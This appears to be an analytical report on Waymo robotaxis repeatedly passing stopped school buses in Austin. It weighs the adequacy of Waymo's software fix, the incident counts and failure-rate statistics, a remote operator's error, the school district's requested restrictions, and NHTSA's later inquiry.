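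The filing describes Waymo's testing of the fix only with the phrase "Following successful validation". It doesn't state the number of tests, the pass mark, or whether Waymo used log replay, other simulation or a track. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had requested every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria and findings. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

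The road evidence soon looked less reassuring. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the fix.

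That explanation can't account for later incidents. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car slowed for a school bus but did not stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026.

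Those counts are compatible with a partial improvement. There were four more incidents in roughly six weeks of school, allowing for holidays, when about nine would be expected at the earlier rate. If the rate had not changed, there would be a chance of about 5% of seeing four or fewer. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives a count of at least two dozen, and with 24 that chance would be about 12%. Waymo told CBS News that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but even if that was true, the passings had not stopped.

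Some of the incidents had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, examined one from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the feature that avoids blocking buses would not have prevented this. Waymo also told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was a concern too.

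Replaying the recorded incidents with the new software could have shown whether it corrected the original behaviour, but not whether other causes remained. A few hundred random encounters would also have been too few to show that the failure rate had fallen. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 1,000 stopped buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.15%. Even without a fix, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no violations in 300 encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.15% would take about 2,000 encounters without a violation.

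The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited by CBS News. The company argued that its cars handled school buses more safely than human drivers, and noted that the district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Human drivers make far more trips, so the comparison should use violations per encounter with a school bus.

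Waymo was more cautious in two recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water, so it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it developed a remedy. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Waymo may have been less cautious in the school-bus case because it had already installed a remedy that it considered successful. But once further violations occurred, a temporary restriction during school hours would have limited the risk while engineers looked for other causes.

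In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. In the Austin counts up to January, most incidents happened before then, so NHTSA is probably including later months or other cities, or counting a narrower kind of incident.

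Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It had said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week over 20 weeks of school, 40,000 encounters without a citation would be strong evidence that the citation rate was below about one in 13,000. The rate of illegal passes could be higher, because a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, for example if the bus has no camera. NHTSA would need Waymo's own recordings of those encounters to find out how often its cars still passed buses illegally.
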